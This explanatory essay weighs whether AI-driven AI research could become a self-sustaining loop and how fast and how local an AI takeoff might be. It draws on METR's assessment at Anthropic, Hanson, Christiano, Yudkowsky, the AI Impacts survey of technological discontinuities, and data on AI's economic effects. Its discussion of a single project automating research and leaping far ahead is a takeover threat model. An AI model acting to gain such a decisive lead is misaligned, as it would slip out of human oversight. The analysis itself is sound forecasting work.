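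Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling progress requires a much larger boost to the researchers. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more chips, and since the growth in chips hadn't sped up, algorithms had to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms, labour must have risen by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. The faster pace also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so she puts the boost needed by now at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a twelvefold boost.

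If she is right, AI has already added an enormous amount of research labour. But in her calculation, bottlenecks limit how much that labour speeds up the search for better algorithms. Labour has an exponent of 0.5, far below the λ of 1.40 in Li and colleagues' example. If β is about 1, a loop with an exponent of 0.5 couldn't sustain itself unless the supply of experiments also grew.

### Faster progress and self-sustaining progress

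A doubled pace doesn't show that λ is larger than β. A feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed things up. If each improvement leads to 0.6 of a further improvement, that leads to 0.36 of another, and so on, the total is 2.5 times the original:

**long-run speed-up = 1 / (1 − strength of the loop)**

This holds when the feedback strength is below 1 and the other inputs, such as chips and staff, keep growing as before. A loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of progress but does not raise it further. If the strength reaches 1, the sum has no limit and progress keeps accelerating.

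Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the feedback directly in September 2026. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Feedback at three fifths of the required strength would speed up progress 2.5-fold in the long run but would not cause an explosion. They call the calculation rough and think the figure has been rising.

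METR's doubling fits this estimate fairly well. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. A loop with a strength of about 0.4 would eventually produce that increase. The doubling also fits a stronger loop that started only recently. The two loops look alike at first and differ only in whether the pace keeps rising.

It could take a while to tell accelerating research from research at a steady pace. Li and colleagues calculate how many discoveries an ideal observer would need to see to do so. With their values for software, their formula gives about 45 discoveries if each one improves software by 5% and the observer accepts a 5% risk of error. By then software would be nine times better, and progress would be more than twice as fast as at the start.

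METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters more for the theory than the doubling does, because weak links and shortages of computing power should appear as bottlenecks. Outsiders can't check it, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster.

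The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment for the assessment, but it admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

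In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

To estimate the loop's strength properly, economists need to know how fast a laboratory's algorithms improve, how it divides its research budget between people, experiments and AI workers, and how many of its advances come from AI. Anthropic has the first figure but withheld it. No laboratory publishes how much computing power its AI workers use.

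## How sudden a change would be

A self-sustaining feedback loop could take decades or weeks to transform the world economy. It could work through many companies at once or mainly through one. Writers use "discontinuous" for at least three separate claims: that growth will become much faster, that the speedup will happen quickly, and that one project or country will leap far ahead of the rest.

Any of these can be true without the others. The Industrial Revolution made growth about fifty times faster, but it took centuries and spread to many countries. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly and only the United States had them for four years, but they didn't make the world economy grow faster.

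Growth can become extremely fast without a sudden jump in any year. Suppose the world economy grows by 3% this year, and the growth rate then rises by a tenth every year, to 3.3%, 3.63% and so on. Growth reaches 7.8% after ten years and 20% after twenty, and after 37 years output more than doubles in a single year. A forecaster who expected each year's growth rate to match the previous year's would never be off by more than a tenth, while one who expected growth to stay at 3% would underestimate the rate after 37 years by a factor of 34.

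Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

### How long the farming and industrial transitions took

Farming took roughly 2,500 years to spread from Greece to Britain, but once there it replaced most foraging within a few centuries. English productivity started to grow around 1600 and grew faster from around 1810, so the first industrial transition took about two centuries. Later countries, such as South Korea, could copy earlier ones and industrialized faster. Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum puts the worldwide change to farming at a few millennia and the change to industry at a few centuries.

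Those times are long in years, but Hanson compares them with how long the economy took to double beforehand. The table makes this comparison using round figures of 5,000 and 300 years and the doubling times from his preferred fit.

| Transition | Time taken worldwide | Doubling time beforehand | Time taken as a share of that doubling time | Same share of today's 19-year doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
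| Foraging to farming | 5,000 years | 224,000 years | 2% | 5 months |
| Farming to industry | 300 years | 909 years | 33% | 6 years |

The AI transition looks so short because the economy now doubles in decades instead of centuries or millennia. Hanson calculated that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, measured in doubling times, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal fluctuations. It might then grow a millionfold over the next two years.

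The five-month figure depends on the very uncertain growth rate of foragers. A shorter forager era would imply a doubling time of 23,000 years, which would raise the figure to four years.

The result also depends on which doublings one counts. In the earlier example, a farming economy starts at 1,000 units and doubles every 900 years, while an industrial one starts at 1 unit and doubles every 15. Industry goes from 3% to about 97% of the total in 150 years, a sixth of the old doubling time. But total output doubles five times in those 150 years, so the transition is long when measured by the doublings that occur during it.

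Hanson's measure would be a good guide if the old doubling time determined how long a transition takes, but it's hard to see why it should. Harvests and birth rates limited how quickly farmers could multiply, however slowly the forager population had grown before them. Similarly, an AI transition would depend on how long it takes to train models, build power stations and change laws.

### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

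Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes a test proposed by Christiano, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

"Slow" is misleading here, because doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, about five times the recent rate. The path that starts at 3% growth easily meets the test, because a four-year doubling comes about fifteen years before the first one-year doubling.

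Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already enormously valuable. If the best system could make the economy grow by 100% a year, its predecessors might make it grow by 50%, and he thinks the two would probably be years apart. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

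Yudkowsky answers that a system can have nearly all of the necessary technology and still produce almost none of the effect. A nuclear reactor just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction produces hardly any power, and chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours, don't get even a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also thinks that regulation and habit will hold back weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if approval takes months. He therefore expects output to stay near its trend until an AI can get around such obstacles.

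AI Impacts applied a general version of Christiano's test to past world output, checking whether every doubling had followed an earlier one that took no more than four times as long. The clearest exception was the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, since output had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. The first doubling after farming began was probably another exception. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception, so it counts as a slow takeoff. The result for the Industrial Revolution is much more reliable, because the figures for early farming come mostly from DeLong's estimates, which are partly guesswork.

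### A fast sector inside a slow economy

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could advance steadily and still fail Christiano's test, because a sector's growth hardly affects total output until the sector is large. In the table, an AI sector starts at a thousandth of the economy and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows by 3%.

| Year | Rest of the economy | AI sector | AI's share of the total | Growth of the total since the previous year |
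|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | |
| 1 | 1,030 | 5 | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 1,061 | 25 | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 1,093 | 125 | 10% | 12% |
| 4 | 1,126 | 625 | 36% | 44% |
| 5 | 1,159 | 3,125 | 73% | 145% |

Each part of this economy has a constant growth rate. Total output grows by only 75% in the first four years and then more than doubles in the fifth, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. If the AI sector tripled each year instead, total output would double over four years before it doubled in a single year, and the takeoff would be slow.

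Real sectors seldom keep growing like this. Hanson notes that many parts of the economy grow much faster than the whole for a time, but nearly all of them slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. Falling prices can also keep a sector's share of the economy from rising. If the quantity of AI services sold grew fivefold each year while their price fell by 80%, customers would spend no more on them, and AI's share would not rise.

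### Whether one project could leap ahead

Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long public debate in 2008 about whether AI would advance suddenly in one place. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of "a fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours. He expected the resulting AI to be far smarter than anything else and able to quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

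Hanson summarised the argument in three steps. First, a machine can rewrite its own code and redesign its hardware, while people can barely change their brains. Second, the machine improves faster as it gets smarter. Third, the system that grows faster eventually wins, whatever its initial disadvantage. For example, if a project started with a thousandth of the rest of the world's capability and doubled every week while the rest of the world stood still, it would catch up in ten weeks.

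In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's grouping of AI with farming and industry, because calling them all singularities assumes that they work alike. He argued that a self-improving AI would be different because it would improve the process that produces its improvements. Natural selection produced cats and dinosaurs, but its products rarely made natural selection itself work better, apart from exceptions such as sexual reproduction. Science likewise left the brain unchanged. Yudkowsky expected either very little progress, if the AI was too weak to find useful changes, or an explosion.

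Hanson replied that the gains from farming and industry spread widely, because neighbours could trade with the pioneers and copy them. His IEEE Spectrum article also gives a reason to expect smooth progress. Most improvements are small and come from the many people who build and use a technology. The world economy has more parts and more users than anything else people have made, so it should improve more smoothly than any single machine.

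History mostly supports Hanson, since Britain industrialised first and the United States overtook it within about a century. But even a temporary lead brought great power. Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's land at the height of its empire, and farmers took over much of the land where foragers had lived. A commenter on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias also objected that AI would replace human brains and compete with people directly, whereas farming and industry were ideas that people could adopt.

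The faster AI capability grows, the larger the lead a project gets from a given head start. If capability doubles every six months, a project three months ahead of its rivals is 41% more capable. If it doubles every week, the same three months make the project about 8,000 times as capable. So Yudkowsky's claim that the change would be local depends heavily on his claim that it would be fast.

No single project has a large lead so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), describes a handful of leading American developers, along with rapidly improving models, many of them Chinese, that anyone can download. One company could gain a large lead if it automated its research well before the others and kept its best models for itself.

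### Sudden jumps in past technologies

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for past technologies that improved abruptly. It measures each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

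A study of 38 trends in about 21 areas found jumps equal to at least ten years of progress in 20 of the trends, and at least a hundred years in 15. In many cases the earlier trend was too messy to extrapolate. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
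| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
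| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature without electrical resistance | 140 |

Several of these jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of aeroplanes, which got steadily faster for years but couldn't set an Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were around four times as fast as the best ocean liners. AI could produce a jump in the same way if employers can't use it for a job until it does every part of the job reliably.

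Whether a change counts as a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. A sudden rise in economic growth could likewise depart from an exponential trend but stay close to a hyperbolic one.

Most of the jumps were in single features, such as height or size, and such jumps didn't always make the product more useful. The steamship *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was quicker for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Jumps of ten years or more occurred in 13 of the 16 trends for product features, but in only 2 of the 6 that measured how well a product did its main job. The ratings of the best chess programs had no such jump between 1984 and 2018.

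The survey probably makes sudden jumps look more common than they are, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain one. About a third of the trends had a clear jump of more than a century. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the share to 8%. AI Impacts considered arguments that human-level AI is more likely to jump than other technologies, and found them uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

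Even the largest of these jumps had little effect on world output. Hanson found no single technology that visibly sped up growth between 1950 and 2003. The survey is therefore better evidence about how often an AI system might suddenly gain an ability than about how quickly the economy would change afterwards.

### Why new technologies spread slowly

Jason Crawford argued in a 2024 Roots of Progress newsletter that big technological transitions take decades or centuries. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, but it could only pump water, burned enormous amounts of coal and was too heavy to move. It took more than fifty years for factories to use steam engines widely, and about a hundred for steamships and locomotives to arrive. Two centuries after Newcomen, farmers still ploughed with horses. Railways had at first increased the demand for horses, which carried goods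 between the station and the farm.

Electric motors went through a similar delay of about fifty years. Factory owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big motor. To gain more, they had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the machines to suit the flow of work. Crawford thinks AI will need similar changes and expects the transition to take decades. But he doesn't expect it to be small, and considers sustained growth of more than 10% a year a reasonable possibility.

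In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general version of this argument. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, getting people to use them, and reorganising work around them. Methods can improve very fast, but the later stages are limited by how quickly people and institutions adapt, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

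This argument is strong for existing companies but weaker if AI becomes able to do whole jobs, because new companies could then organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower ones. Software also spreads over the Internet, while steam engines had to be shipped, and AI has improved much faster than steam engines did. Crawford described AI as having "scant ability to plan or to fact-check". Two years later, Carollo and colleagues reported that AI models were completing longer and longer software projects, and cited the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

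### Fast progress in AI and small effects on output

AI's effect on the economy has been small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on them exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. Shareholders have also spent more as the stock market rose. Together, the two effects have raised GDP by about 0.6%.

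Furman got these figures by using the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with a simulated one without the boom. They measure the spending AI has caused. They exclude any productivity gains from AI, and Furman describes the signs of such gains as "debatable and not large".

Other evidence on productivity is similar. Carollo and colleagues find that AI use is growing quickly, but most companies use it lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly has causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment, that rose by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026. Output per hour rose by about 2.5% over the same period. A single year of such data is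 noisy, but it doesn't show a boom.

These figures are evidence against the view that better AI would raise output immediately, but they are much weaker evidence about output over the next five years. In the fast-sector example, AI raised total growth by less than half a percentage point in the first year, and four years later the economy more than doubled.

### What each side expects next

In July 2026 Furman told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that American productivity growth would probably rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. At 2.5%, output per hour doubles in 28 years instead of 47. He thinks only about a tenth of companies have worked out how to get large gains from AI. Some others are less productive for now because they have hired people to experiment with it. As companies learn, productivity would rise even if the models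 stopped improving.

Crawford, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect large gains in AI ability over the next few years, but slower gains in output as companies reorganise. If Christiano is right, world growth should climb well above its usual range, reaching about 19% a year before output first doubles in a single year. Hanson also expects a visible acceleration, but a much shorter one, and he expects many companies and countries to share the gains.

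Yudkowsky expects no such warning in the output figures, so small effects on output fit his view as well as Narayanan and Kapoor's, though they disagree about almost everything that follows. The gap between the leading AI developer and its closest rivals would be more informative. It would have to widen enormously within weeks for Yudkowsky to be right, while slow adoption by ordinary companies would leave it largely unchanged.
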